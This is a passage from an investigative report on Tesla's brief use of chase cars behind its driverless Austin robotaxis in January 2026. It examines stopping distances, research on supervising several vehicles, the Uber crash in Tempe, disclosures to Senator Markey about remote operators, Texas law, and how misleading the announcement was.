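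In their replies to Markey, companies gave figures for network delay in working services. Waymo reported a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centers and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. May Mobility reported 100 to 140 milliseconds, and Nuro "a few hundred milliseconds" in total. Tesla did not answer the latency question in its published answers. The reported figures are for links to office staff who give advice, so they exclude the time a car would take to act on an emergency stop.

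Using 0.7 seconds for the reaction and 0.15 seconds for each trip across the network gives these distances:

| Who sends the stop | Total delay | Distance to stop from 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Person in the driver's seat, using the brake pedal | 0.7 s | 31 m |
| Follower watching through the windshield | 0.85 s | 34 m |
| Person watching by video, in an office or a chase car | 1.0 s | 36 m |
| Follower who notices the danger one second late | 1.85 s | 49 m |

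The passenger-seat monitor belongs near the top of the table, though the button and the software add an unknown delay. For a monitor in the chase car, the link adds only about 2 meters to the stopping distance. Even if the command took 750 milliseconds to take effect, as steering sometimes did in the 5G test, the driverless car would stop in about 43 meters.

Electrek was therefore right that a trailing car reduces latency, but the saving is small, about 2 meters at this speed. It comes from seeing the road directly instead of on a screen. Being close to the robotaxi barely speeds up a command sent over the phone network. Waymo told Markey that its US centers are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency to its cars. A direct radio link between the two Teslas could be faster, but there is no evidence that they had one.

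Seeing the danger late adds far more distance, almost 16 meters for each second. The follower can easily lose a second when the robotaxi blocks the view of the pedestrian and the first sign of trouble is that the robotaxi fails to slow down. The follower also has to decide whether the software has missed the pedestrian or is about to brake by itself. A monitor in the front seat has to make the same decision, but can see the pedestrian.

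The strength of the braking matters just as much. Nobody outside Tesla knows how hard a robotaxi brakes when a person orders it to stop. At 3 meters per second squared, which is more comfortable for passengers, the stopping distance with a follower in control grows from 34 meters to 54. Ferguson pointed out in Nuro's petition that an empty vehicle can stop or swerve in ways that would not be plausible with passengers inside. Nuro's chase crews also worked at 25 mph or less, where a car braking at the firmer rate needs only about 20 meters to stop, including the delay. Tesla's followers had to stop a faster car with people in the back seat.

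## Whether one person can safely watch two cars

The stopping distances above apply to a follower who gives the robotaxi their full attention, but someone alone in a chase car also has to watch their own car. The commenter citizenjs pointed this out under Electrek's article on the trailing cars and wrote that Tesla had "introduced a new safety problem".

### Where the charge came from

The comment by citizenjs contains two worries. The first is that a person alone in the trailing car has to divide their attention between two cars. The second is that both cars might make the same wrong decision together, since they are presumably running the same FSD software in almost the same place, with the same traffic and road layout. citizenjs asked whether one person could cope with that.

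Electrek displayed the comment, which had 62 likes, in the middle of the article. In the article, Electrek criticized the chase cars as misleading, expensive and impossible to scale up, but did not argue that they were dangerous. The Cool Down, an environmental news site, then put the "new safety problem" in a headline and attributed the wider criticism to "critics". Several outlets had made that wider criticism, but the argument about watching two cars started with one commenter.

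citizenjs was also more careful than the phrase suggests. The comment begins "Unless there's two people in the trailing car", and the worry about matching mistakes is a question. Anyone who repeats the phrase without those conditions turns a question about an unknown crew into a statement about what Tesla did.

Jing Feng, a professor of human factors psychology at North Carolina State University, made a very similar point in March 2026, though Feng was discussing remote operators rather than Tesla's chase cars. In NC State's *How a New System Could Help the Remote Drivers* (2026), Feng says that remote operators monitor two vehicles very well but do much worse with four. Feng adds that an accident can be more likely when two vehicles are close together and both meet something unexpected at the same time, such as another vehicle behaving erratically. A chase car and its robotaxi are about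 as close together as two supervised vehicles can get. They also wouldn't need to share software to run into trouble at once, because one erratic driver nearby could affect both.

### What nobody has confirmed

Both worries apply only if the chase car had one occupant, and the worry about matching mistakes also requires that FSD was driving the chase car. Nobody has confirmed either condition.

Tomorrow's World Today says each chase car carried two engineers with laptops, but it names no source and calls the Model Ys in Austin "Cybercabs", which is the name of a different Tesla model. The report is too weak to establish how many people were in each car. If there were two, one could have driven while the other watched the robotaxi, and most of citizenjs's argument would fail. But if the second person was busy taking notes, the driver still had to watch both cars.

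If the follower was alone but drove by hand, the software was driving only one of the cars, so it could not make the same mistake in both. The follower would still have had to divide their attention between driving one car and supervising the other.

FSD would have made steering and braking easier for a follower who was alone, but the follower would still have had to watch the chase car. Tesla requires customers to stay fully engaged in the driving, which would leave a follower using the customer version no attention to spare for the robotaxi. Tesla may have given its employees a different version or different rules, but nobody outside the company has seen either.

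### Experiments on watching several cars

In *Simultaneous Remote Monitoring of Multiple Automated Vehicles*, Shoffner and Feng (2024) compared monitoring one car with monitoring two. Participants watched displays of simulated automated vehicles and tried to detect failures. They were about as accurate with two vehicles as with one, but their workload was higher. This is the most direct evidence against the worry about divided attention, although Shoffner and Feng describe the study as an initial look.

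*Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (Bogg and Birrell, 2025) found that two cars might be too few. In the study, 24 people watched three, five, seven and nine simulated cars in a suburban setting modeled on Coventry, England. Participants understood the situation best with five cars and monitored best with five to seven. With only three, they tended to micromanage and call for help that the cars did not need. Birrell said in Coventry University's press release that five vehicles were enough to keep operations efficient without overwhelming the operator.

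The paper's abstract reports that people could manage nine cars for a while without a significant loss of performance, but Highways News' *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* reports that performance with nine "dropped considerably". The abstract is the better source, and the disagreement hardly matters for someone watching two cars.

The Coventry task was much slower than a chase crew's, so even if people can comfortably watch five cars in that study, one person may not be able to safely watch two from a chase car. Bogg and Birrell's second paper, *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026), describes the task in detail. Each participant sat in front of a 50-inch screen for four 15-minute trials, one for each fleet size, and looked for cars that had become stuck. About once every ten minutes, each car stopped in a way that might call for help, for example by staying put after a light turned green.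 These stops lasted 51 seconds on average. The participant only had to decide whether to pass the car to a separate, imaginary remote driver.

Highways News gives the average response time as 13 seconds. That is fine for a stationary car, but a robotaxi at 35 mph covers about 200 meters in that time. The experiment therefore shows that people can keep track of several cars, but not how quickly they would catch a moving car's mistake.

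The simulated cars also helped their supervisors by displaying a colored border and a text message explaining why they had stopped. Participants intervened 92% of the time when a car requested it and left the car alone 94% of the time when it did not. They mostly followed the car's prompts, which does not help when the software has not detected its mistake.

People were also more likely to intervene the longer a car stood still, whether or not it needed help. Bogg and Birrell put this down partly to action bias, the feeling that doing something is more responsible than waiting. In a control room, acting on that feeling results in an unnecessary handover. If a chase crew had a stop button, the same bias could lead them to make a robotaxi brake in traffic for no reason.

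In those experiments, a problem usually came up in one car at a time. Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, studied what happens when several cars ask for help at once. They tested 23 people with no experience of remote control in a simulation of highway road works. Between one and four cars needed guidance, always starting together, and each participant had 120 seconds to get them all through with a mouse and keyboard.

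Going from one car to two raised the participants' average workload from 5.50 to 7.77 on a 20-point scale. The cars also strayed about 17% farther from the middle of the lane, averaged along the route. As the number of cars rose, participants missed more requests and left cars waiting longer for instructions.

The controls made a large difference. People did best when they picked from a few paths the car suggested, and worst when they had to draw the path themselves. That favors a single stop button over more elaborate controls. But the cars in Colley and colleagues' study braked and avoided collisions on their own, so a neglected car waited and held up traffic. A robotaxi that has misjudged a junction may keep moving while the follower is busy with the other car.

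None of these participants was driving a car while supervising another. Newcastle University's *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers’ reaction time* (2024) reports that a competing reading task slowed remote drivers' reactions by an average of 5.3 seconds. A car at 25 mph travels 59 meters in that time.

Watching a robotaxi should be much less distracting than reading, because the robotaxi is straight ahead, where the chase driver is already looking. Many hazards also threaten both cars. But the two jobs conflict when a cyclist comes up beside the chase car, or when the driver looks down at a laptop to check the robotaxi's data. So whether the driver had a screen may matter as much as whether they had to watch one car or two.

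*What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* (Bogg, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on remote operation and rejects the idea that remote staff can easily replace safety officers inside the vehicle. Its reasons include fragmented attention and less capacity to intervene in time. A chase driver has a better view than someone in an office, so not all of these objections apply to chase cars, but fragmented attention does.

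On this evidence, one person can probably notice most problems in two cars when there are several seconds to spare. The evidence is much less reassuring about emergencies, and nobody in these experiments had to drive while watching the cars.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

Supervision can fail even when one person is watching only one car. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software was driving, but an operator assigned to only that car sat in the driver's seat and could steer or brake.

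The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the operator's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. The operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down toward the phone, and glanced at it 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. The final glance began six seconds before the impact and ended about one second before it. The investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

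The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and described it as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system closely because it rarely fails. Complacency gets worse as the software gets better, since the supervisor sees fewer failures. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, safety researcher Phil Koopman warns of the same effect in people who supervise from a distance after long periods with nothing to do. It also sets in quickly. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving* (2025) reports a survey of driverless-taxi test operators in which 43.8% said they felt bored and tired after an hour.

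The crash also bears on how many people a car needs. Uber originally put two people in each test car, one behind the wheel to watch the road and one in the passenger seat to record unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, about five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel. It had installed a tablet that made recording easier, and with one person per car it could run more cars.

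The NTSB concluded that this change increased the demands on the remaining operator and removed a layer of safety. A second person could have noticed the pedestrian or reminded the operator to watch the road. The added recording work does not seem to have caused the distraction, though. The operator told investigators that they had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its data showed that they had not. The Tempe crash is therefore much better evidence that a person working alone can stop paying attention without anyone noticing than that a second task overloads people.

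When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. The one behind the wheel was responsible only for watching the road and taking over in an emergency. If that person looked away from the road for several seconds, a camera system immediately alerted the operator in the car and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also cut its top test speed from 45 mph to 25.

A Tesla employee alone in a chase car would have been in the position the NTSB criticized, but would also have had to drive, which is a bigger second job than entering notes on a tablet. Two employees with separate jobs would have been closer to Uber's arrangement after the crash. Driving by hand would have relieved some of a lone employee's boredom and kept them from watching television for a third of the trip. It would have kept their attention on the road, but not necessarily on the robotaxi.

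### When both cars go wrong together

An average workload can make supervision look easier than it is. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) gives an example in which a supervisor needs 60 seconds to handle one highway merge per trip. This takes up 5.55% of each trip, so one supervisor could in theory cover 18 cars, but only if the merges come one after another, "without gaps or delays". A chase car and its robotaxi don't meet this condition, because they reach every merge within a couple of seconds of each other.

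In a common-cause failure, two systems fail together because the same flaw or the same situation affects both. If Tesla used FSD in both cars, a flaw in FSD could affect both. A difficult situation can also be enough on its own. Koopman, in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, notes that freshly poured concrete in a construction zone has caused problems for two robotaxi companies. Heavy traffic is a more ordinary example. It was the main reason for taking over in the survey of driverless-taxi operators, at 59.4%, and a car following another is usually in the same traffic.

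A calculation with invented numbers shows how much failures that affect both cars raise the risk. Suppose each car needs a person's help once per 1,000 miles. At 25 mph a car covers 0.0347 miles in five seconds, so the chance that it needs help in a given five seconds is about 3.5 in 100,000. If the two cars fail independently, the chance that both need help in the same five seconds is about 1.2 in a billion. If 10% of failures affect both cars, that chance rises to roughly a tenth of the chance for one car, or 3.5 in a million.

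| Illustration, not measured data | Chance in a given 5 seconds | On average, once every |
|---|---|---|
| One particular car needs help | 3.5 in 100,000 | 1,000 miles |
| Both need help, failures independent | 1.2 in a billion | 29 million miles |
| Both need help, 10% of failures shared | 3.5 in a million | 10,000 miles |

If one in ten failures affects both cars, both are nearly 3,000 times more likely to fail at once than if their failures were independent. This is the best part of citizenjs's argument, because even a modest overlap makes it a serious mistake to assume independence and dismiss the danger.

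The rate of one per 1,000 miles is a guess. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin, or about one per 57,000 miles. A car should need help more often than it crashes, especially since monitors were aboard for nearly all of those miles and may have prevented some crashes. Another rough comparison is a trip from Los Angeles to New York on the customer version of FSD, which Hurd reported in The Drive. The driver never had to take over, but the software twice ran into errors that would have forced an immediate handover in an earlier version. Two in nearly 3,000 miles is close to the assumed rate, but it was one trip, and much of it was presumably on highways.

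No evidence supports the 10% figure. It could be much higher if both cars ran identical software, or close to zero if a person drove the chase car, except in situations that a human driver would also mishandle.

Tesla also used the chase cars for only a short time. If three robotaxis had each driven ten hours a day at 25 mph for five days, they would have covered 3,750 miles. At a rate of one shared failure per 10,000 miles, the chance of at least one over that distance is about 31%. An operator that ran a fleet this way for a year would have to expect shared failures.

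The two cars would usually go wrong at slightly different times. With an 11-meter gap, the chase car reaches a confusing lane marking about 1.4 seconds after the robotaxi at 25 mph. An alert chase driver might see the robotaxi swerve and grab their own wheel in time. But a driver who has to stop the robotaxi and then take over the chase car must react twice. At 0.7 seconds per reaction, which is what volunteers need in a laboratory, that would use up the whole 1.4 seconds. The chase car may not repeat the mistake at all, because its software is processing a different scene, with a robotaxi in front.

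Ordinary lapses of attention could easily matter more than double failures. With the same invented numbers, about 1.8 failures per 1,000 miles affect only one of the two cars. If watching two cars makes the follower miss just 6% of those, that adds about one missed failure every 10,000 miles, which is about how often double failures occur.

### Safer than which alternative

The reply to citizenjs, that even a distracted follower may be better than nobody, can be right if the chase car is compared with a robotaxi driving alone. The charge of a "new" problem can also be right, but it makes more sense in comparison with the old arrangement, in which a monitor sat in the robotaxi and had no other car to watch.

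A passenger is probably better off with a follower who can stop the car than with no one nearby. The comparison is harder for other people on the street, because the chase car is a second vehicle that can hit them. If FSD drives both cars and each makes mistakes at the same rate, the pair makes twice as many mistakes as one robotaxi, so a lone follower has to catch more than half of them to let fewer through than a single unwatched robotaxi would. To match a monitor who caught 90% of one car's mistakes, the follower would have to catch 95% of both cars' mistakes, with a worse view of the road ahead of the robotaxi.

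A follower who drives the chase car carefully by hand adds little danger, because human drivers make serious mistakes far less often than once per 1,000 miles. According to Tesla's own safety reports, as cited by Fortune, the average American Tesla driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles. The follower therefore needs to catch only a few of the robotaxi's mistakes to make the arrangement safer than having no chase car. To do as well as the monitor in the passenger seat, though, the follower would have to catch nearly as many mistakes as the monitor did, while also driving.

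## Whether supervision was removed or only moved

Supervising a driverless car involves watching the road, deciding when to intervene, stopping or steering the car, and recovering it if it gets stuck. When Tesla took the monitor out of the robotaxi, some of these tasks could go to the chase car and others to office staff. Electrek treated them as one job when it wrote that Tesla had "simply moved" the monitor to a chase car.

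### Who could do each task

The office column below follows Tesla's March 2026 account. The chase car column depends on what equipment the crews had, which nobody outside Tesla knows.

| Task | Monitor in the robotaxi | Crew in a chase car | Office staff only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | Throughout the trip, with a clear view ahead | Probably throughout the trip, with the view ahead partly blocked | Only after the car or a rider asks for help |
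| Deciding to intervene | The monitor | The crew, if that was part of their job | Staff, but only after a request |
| Stopping or steering | A stop button; wheel and pedals only from the driver's seat | Perhaps a stop command; almost certainly no steering at city speeds | No known emergency stop; steering only at very low speed |
| Recovering a stuck car | Walks around to the driver's door and drives | Walks up and drives, if Tesla gave them access | Advises the software, then drives remotely at up to 10 mph |

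If the chase car crews had a stop command, Tesla had moved most of the passenger-seat monitor's job to a worse position. If they could only watch and take notes, Tesla still had people watching, but they could no longer prevent a crash. Electrek's headline fits the first case well but is a poor description of the second.

The bigger change comes when the chase car leaves and only the office staff remain. They wait for a request, so either the software has to detect its own mistake or a passenger has to notice it and call. A call will probably help if the car is stuck at a green light, but help will not come in time if the car is swinging into oncoming traffic.

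### What Tesla told Senator Markey

On February 3, 2026, Senator Edward Markey sent questions to seven driverless-vehicle companies. Tesla's reply, dated March 26, is the most detailed public account of what the company's office staff do. By then, according to Musk, the chase cars had been gone for about two months.

Tesla's remote staff work in Austin and in Palo Alto, California, and the Palo Alto team backs up the Austin service. They watch a queue of help requests, not the cars. Internal software assigns each employee to a car, and employees "do not connect to vehicles at will". Once connected, they can talk to the riders, advise the car or change its path.

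Remote employees can also drive the car directly, but Tesla calls this the last resort. An employee can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the car then goes no faster than 10 mph. Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla gives a stricter condition, that direct control starts only "from a stationary position". Under either rule, a remote employee could not take control of a robotaxi doing 35 mph. Tesla says direct control is meant for moving a badly placed car without waiting for a field employee or the fire department. Tesla had used this form of recovery at least once, in the crash where a monitor asked for help and a remote employee took over the driving.

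The letter therefore doesn't support the idea that office staff had taken over constant watching from the monitor, but it doesn't completely rule this out for January. Tesla was describing how one group of employees worked in March, and another team could have watched the first driverless trips. Fewer than ten robotaxis were usually on the road in January, so Tesla could easily have assigned one person to each.

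On January 22, the day of the launch, Electrek said in its first article that there was "substantial evidence" that Tesla relied heavily on remote monitoring. It pointed to a photo Tesla had released of its robotaxi control room, with steering wheels in the background. But Tesla also needs steering wheels there because it lets staff drive stuck cars remotely at 10 mph. So while the photo is good evidence that Tesla could drive a car remotely, it is poor evidence that anyone was watching the cars when they were traveling at speed.

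Tesla left several of Markey's questions unanswered, saying that full answers would reveal trade secrets and confidential practices:

- how often remote staff help a car, and how often their help changes what it was going to do;
- how long a request or an instruction takes to get through;
- which crashes or near misses involved remote staff;
- the internal rules for remote work, including how many cars one person covers.

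Tesla also gave the locations of its remote staff but not the number of people at each, which Markey had asked for. The letter mentions neither chase cars nor an emergency stop. Markey's questions were about remote assistance, so Tesla had no particular reason to bring up the chase cars.

None of the seven companies would say how often its staff intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report on the inquiry by Senator Edward J. Markey's office. The office called Tesla's silence "especially concerning" because its staff can drive the cars themselves, and because the company has a history of giving names like "Full Self-Driving" to software that needs constant supervision. The number matters because a car that needs help once a month and a car that needs it on every trip can both run with the front seats empty, but only the first has much claim to be driving without people.

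### The filing in California

Tesla had described the same staff a few weeks earlier, in comments dated February 13 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which was writing new rules for driverless passenger services. Tesla (2026) says in a footnote that remote operators in Austin support the Austin service and that others in the Bay Area provide "an added layer of redundancy". It doesn't mention chase cars. A judge at the commission let Tesla file the comments late (California Public Utilities Commission, *Email Ruling Granting Request to Late File Reply Comments by Tesla, Incorporated*, 2026).

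Tesla made remote operators sound more important in February than in March. In February it told the commission that having operators in the United States helped ensure reliability for "safety-critical interventions", and that their work was sometimes time-sensitive. In March it told Markey that its software was designed to drive safely without remote help. Both statements can be true if operators are seldom needed but matter a lot when they are. Tesla also had different reasons for writing, since in California it was arguing that operators should be in the United States (some of Waymo's are abroad), and in the letter to Markey it was defending the independence of its software.

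The February filing covers two services. In California, Tesla's cars had a driver behind the wheel using FSD as driver assistance. The remote operators in the footnote were assigned to Austin. Electrek's *Tesla admits it still needs drivers and remote operators* combined the two services, describing remote operators in two cities "backing up the in-car drivers". The filing is not evidence that the January robotaxis had a driver, or that California's drivers had remote backup.

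### How Waymo's arrangement differs

Electrek used Waymo as its example of a company that had really removed supervision and whose cars run "genuinely alone, without chase cars". It acknowledged that people still helped when a car got into trouble.

Waymo's reply to Markey largely supports this. Its remote staff answer questions from the cars, but the software can reject their advice. They do not watch cars continuously, and Waymo says it has never used remote driving. Most questions are resolved before anyone answers. Waymo has one tool for moving a car remotely, which staff had used only in training. It prompts a car stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road to move off the road at 2 mph. Tesla's limit is 10 mph, and Tesla does not restrict direct control to one kind of road. Engadget's *Tesla's robotaxis are reportedly remotely driven by humans, sometimes* notes that self-driving companies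 usually avoid remote driving because of signal delay and the limited view through a car's sensors.

Waymo also gave a staffing number that makes its claim about continuous watching believable. It had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars driving over 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If the cars average 15 mph, which is a guess, about 1,600 are moving at any moment, or 23 for each agent. That is far more than the nine slow simulated cars that people in the Coventry experiment could manage for a while. Tesla gave no staff numbers, so the same check is impossible for Austin.

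Waymo's cars also need human help at times, as they did when the power failed across much of San Francisco on December 20, 2025. The cars sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to cross the darkened intersections. There were more requests than the staff could handle, and cars stopped in traffic lanes and in the middle of intersections. Tesla raised this in its California comments and pointed out that its own cars in the city completed every ride. Those cars had drivers in them, so the comparison is little evidence about Tesla's software.

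Advice from remote staff can also cause mistakes. According to Markey's office, federal investigators found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote employee. The software was supposed to reject unsafe advice but failed to do so in this case.

If the followers could intervene, Tesla's cars were more closely supervised than Waymo's in the first week, as Electrek said. By March, if Tesla's letter is complete, the two companies supervised cars without monitors in a similar way, except for the large difference that Tesla's staff could drive the cars. Similar staffing doesn't mean the software was equally good. Waymo told Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles it had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers in the same areas. Tesla had barely started carrying passengers in driverless cars.

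### Whether the announcement misled people

Electrek agreed that Musk was "technically telling the truth" in saying there was no safety monitor in the car, but objected to what people would take the sentence to mean. An empty front seat is news because it suggests that the software no longer needs a person to catch its mistakes. That impression was stronger because Musk had just told an audience in Davos that Tesla had "solved autonomy". Electrek defines unsupervised driving as driving safely "without any human backup ready to intervene", and an employee following with a stop button would be such a backup.

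SlashGear reached much the same conclusion in milder terms, allowing that the statement might be technically accurate.

The defense also starts from the fact that the sentence was true. Hurd, who was "happy to call Musk out on a fib", decided that Musk had been "quite literal". Musk and Tesla had also reposted Tegtmeyer's video, so they were hardly hiding the chase car. BGR saw the rides as a big step forward even with a monitor possibly nearby, because riders were now alone in the car.

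There is also a good argument that Tesla would have been reckless not to supervise its first empty cars. Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, distinguishes remote help from remote supervision, in which somebody watches a car the whole time and can tell it to move to a safe state. In *Tesla Deploys Robotaxis With Nobody In Them. Are They Unsupervised?*, he strongly suspects that every company, including Waymo, remotely supervised its first empty cars, and writes that it "would be foolish not to". Cruise, another robotaxi developer, is known to have done so. By this standard, Tesla's first week should be compared with Waymo's first week, not with Waymo after 127 million miles. Templeton was writing about remote supervisors, but his argument for caution applies equally to people in a chase car.

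Electrek accepted that the chase cars were "certainly" temporary and for testing, but said the real problem was how Musk presented the rides. That seems right. Sending a chase car was prudent, but that doesn't justify leaving it out of the announcement. Musk could have written that a Tesla would follow the first cars for a few days, and most people would have thought better of the company for it.

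Elluswamy's "unsupervised" is harder to defend than Musk's sentence. Tesla calls the version of its software for owners "FSD (Supervised)", so in the company's vocabulary a car without a responsible driver aboard is unsupervised. A Tesla enthusiast would probably have understood this, but someone reading the news would more likely have thought that no one was supervising the car. That was false if the crew behind could stop it. If the crew could only take notes, the word was defensible, but it still left out that a crew was following, which a passenger might want to know.

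Tesla tends to describe its service by what the software is meant to do, whether or not a person is supervising it. In the letter to Markey, it says that it has run a "fully autonomous" service in Austin since June 2025, but every paying customer rode with a monitor for the first seven months. According to Electrek, a California judge ruled in December 2025 that Tesla's marketing of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" broke the state's false advertising laws. Two months later, Waymo and Tesla were arguing before the California commission about whether a service with a human driver could be advertised as "self-driving" or a "robotaxi". Waymo wanted a ban, and Tesla answered that existing law already dealt with misleading advertising.

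### The rise in Tesla's shares

Electrek called the share price "the real point" of announcements like this one. Tesla's shares rose more than 4% on January 22, and Electrek wrote that most of the rise came after Musk's post.

Other things were pushing Tesla's shares up that day. The whole market rose after President Trump withdrew a threat of tariffs on European allies. Reuters' *Wall Street ends up as investors buoyed by tariff relief, upbeat data* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq gained 0.91% and that all seven of the largest technology stocks rose, led by Meta and Tesla. A stock's movement on a single day also reflects plenty of trading that nobody can explain.

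The announcement probably did affect share prices, though. Bloomberg News' *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Drivers Start in Austin* (2026) reports that Tesla's shares hit their high for the session after Musk's post, up as much as 4% by 2:30 p.m. in New York. The ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft fell more than 3% before recovering some of the loss. Tariff relief should have helped them too, but a new driverless competitor would hurt them, so their fall is better evidence than Tesla's rise that investors were reacting to the robotaxis.

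We can't tell from the prices how much of the rise depended on people not knowing about the chase cars. Tegtmeyer's earlier post had gone up at 1:51 p.m. New York time, only about 40 minutes before Bloomberg's figure, so many buyers had probably not heard of a second car. Some might have bought anyway because they still saw a followed robotaxi as progress. Electrek suggested that Musk worded his post to lift the stock, but a price chart is weak evidence of motive.

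### What Texas law required

In January 2026, Texas did not yet require Tesla to hold a state permit for its driverless cars. The older state rules still in force required a driverless car to comply with traffic law and with state and federal vehicle law, carry a recording device, and be registered and insured, according to a US government summary, the Alternative Fuels Data Center's *Automated Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation Support*. The older law also barred state agencies from regulating how such cars operated, according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), so none of them could have ordered Tesla to use a chase car or to stop using one.

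That older law defined an automated driving system as one capable of driving "without any intervention or supervision by a human operator". Having a chase car did not disqualify a robotaxi, because the definition concerned what the system could do, not whether anyone was watching it on a particular day. A "human operator" also meant a person in the vehicle, so someone in the car behind did not count. The Texas Legislature later deleted the phrase about supervision, as the marked-up text of *S.B. No. 2807* shows.

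Senate Bill 2807 took effect on September 1, 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 90 days after the state's new rules took effect. The last of those rules took effect on February 27, 2026, which made the deadline May 28, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. The bill does not say clearly whether the older wording stayed binding until the deadline. This makes little difference here, because the basic conditions are the same in both versions.

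The delay weakens one explanation for Tesla's decision to put monitors in the driver's seat in September 2025. Electrek and Gizmodo linked that move to the new law, but Tesla did not have to meet the law's requirements for almost nine more months. Tesla may have wanted to prepare early, but its own explanation, that it was being careful on highways, now looks more likely.

Since May 28, a company has needed state authorization to carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. To get it, the company confirms in writing that it has filed its emergency plan and that its vehicles meet the law's conditions, including the older ones on equipment, registration and insurance. The department must approve the application if it is complete. Authorization requires neither a driving test nor any statement about who watches the cars.

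The new law gave the state more power over companies already operating. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend or restrict a company's authorization if a vehicle is unsafe and has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury, but it must first give the company a chance to fix the problem. Operating without authorization is a misdemeanor, and each day is a separate offense. The department also opened a process for the public to report dangerous driverless vehicles (Texas Department of Motor Vehicles, 2026).

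Registration gave outsiders their first official count of the fleet. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026) reported 42 Tesla robotaxis and 577 Waymo vehicles in the state.

The law does require the emergency plan to explain how police and fire crews can reach a human backup, a "fleet support specialist" who is available whenever the vehicle is operating. The specialist answers calls and does not have to watch the road. In the April 27, 2026 version of its plan, Tesla added that its "Robotaxi Mission Control" may send staff to a severe incident. Those staff could do some of what a chase crew could do after a crash, but they would not be there beforehand to prevent it.

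Neither the older law nor the new one mentions chase cars. The new definition of a "human driver" still covers only a person in the automated vehicle who controls at least part of the driving. A monitor in the robotaxi with a stop button might qualify, since braking is part of driving, but a person in a chase car with the same button would not. If Tesla brought the chase cars back now, it would need the same authorization as for a robotaxi that no one follows, and the law would not require it to tell passengers they were being followed.

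## When the chase cars were withdrawn and what happened next

On January 28, 2026, six days after the first driverless rides, Elon Musk told investors on an earnings call that "as of maybe yesterday or so, we actually don't even have a chase car". He added that no one was following the robotaxis in Austin, according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Tesla Q4 2025 Earnings Report* (2026).

The remark confirmed what Joe Tegtmeyer's video had shown, but Musk did not explain what the cars had been for, who rode in them or whether the crews could stop a robotaxi. He then said that Tesla was being "very cautious" because it wanted no injuries or serious accidents. That is consistent with the chase cars being a safety measure, but he could just as well have been describing the slow pace of the whole rollout.

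Musk was vague about the date. He began the sentence with "I think", said "maybe" twice and added "or so". He seems to have meant January 27, though a day earlier or later would also fit. If so, the chase cars ran for about five days. He was more definite that nobody was following the robotaxis at the time of the call, but he made no promise about later.

To check this from outside, somebody had to find a driverless robotaxi and look behind it. That was hard to do in January.

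### Moss's search for a driverless ride

David Moss, the Tesla enthusiast trying to get a ride without a monitor, had taken 42 robotaxi trips by Tuesday, January 27, and every one had an employee in the front. Gizmodo reported that he had taken 54 by Wednesday night, with the same result.

Electrek's *Musk says Tesla could have 2 million robotaxis in a year*, published the day after the call, said the move to chase cars "seemed to just be a temporary stunt", because independent analysis a few days later suggested that the driverless robotaxis could not be found. If so, Musk's statement was true because Tesla had no driverless rides left for chase cars to follow.

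Moss's search is decent evidence that driverless rides were very rare for a customer like Moss, but poor evidence that there were none. Suppose each trip was a random draw from the 32 cars that Ethan McKanna had identified in Austin. If three of them had no monitor, the chance of missing all three on 54 trips is (29/32)^54, or about 0.5%. If only one had no monitor, the chance of missing it is about 18%.

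The trips weren't a random sample, either. A ride-hailing app usually sends a nearby car, so someone who keeps riding around the same area will keep getting the same cars. Tesla may also have limited the driverless cars to certain streets or riders. Musk said the paid rides were randomly selected, but did not say which rides were eligible.

The search is even weaker as a check on the chase cars. Moss had finished 42 of his 54 trips by the day Musk gave for their withdrawal, and took only about a dozen afterward. If three of the 32 cars were driverless, a rider taking 12 random trips would still miss all three 31% of the time. And because Moss never got a driverless ride, he couldn't check from inside one whether a chase car was following.

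On each ride, Moss also saw four or five other Teslas that seemed to be mapping the area. With that many staffed Teslas on the same streets, one could easily end up behind a robotaxi for a few blocks. A short clip of a Tesla behind a robotaxi is therefore weak evidence of a chase car. Tegtmeyer's account is stronger evidence because the car stayed behind the robotaxi for the whole trip.

### How many cars ran without monitors

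On the January call, Musk predicted that the amount of autonomy would increase dramatically every month. He said well over 500 cars were carrying paying customers and expected that number to double about every month. The figure combined Austin with the San Francisco Bay Area, where every car had a driver, so very few of the cars drove with no one in the front seats.

The driverless fleet stayed tiny for months. In mid-March, Electrek reported that Tesla was running one driverless car at a time, in a small part of its Austin service area. Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut* cited a count from later in the spring on Robotaxi Tracker, McKanna's website, which logs rides and vehicles from riders' reports. The site had recorded at most eight driverless cars among the 37 robotaxis in Austin, and at least four of the eight had not been seen in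 the previous 30 days.

Jalopnik concluded that Tesla had apparently cut the fleet to four cars. That's possible, but a car can also drop out of the log because it is in the workshop or because none of its recent passengers used the tracker.

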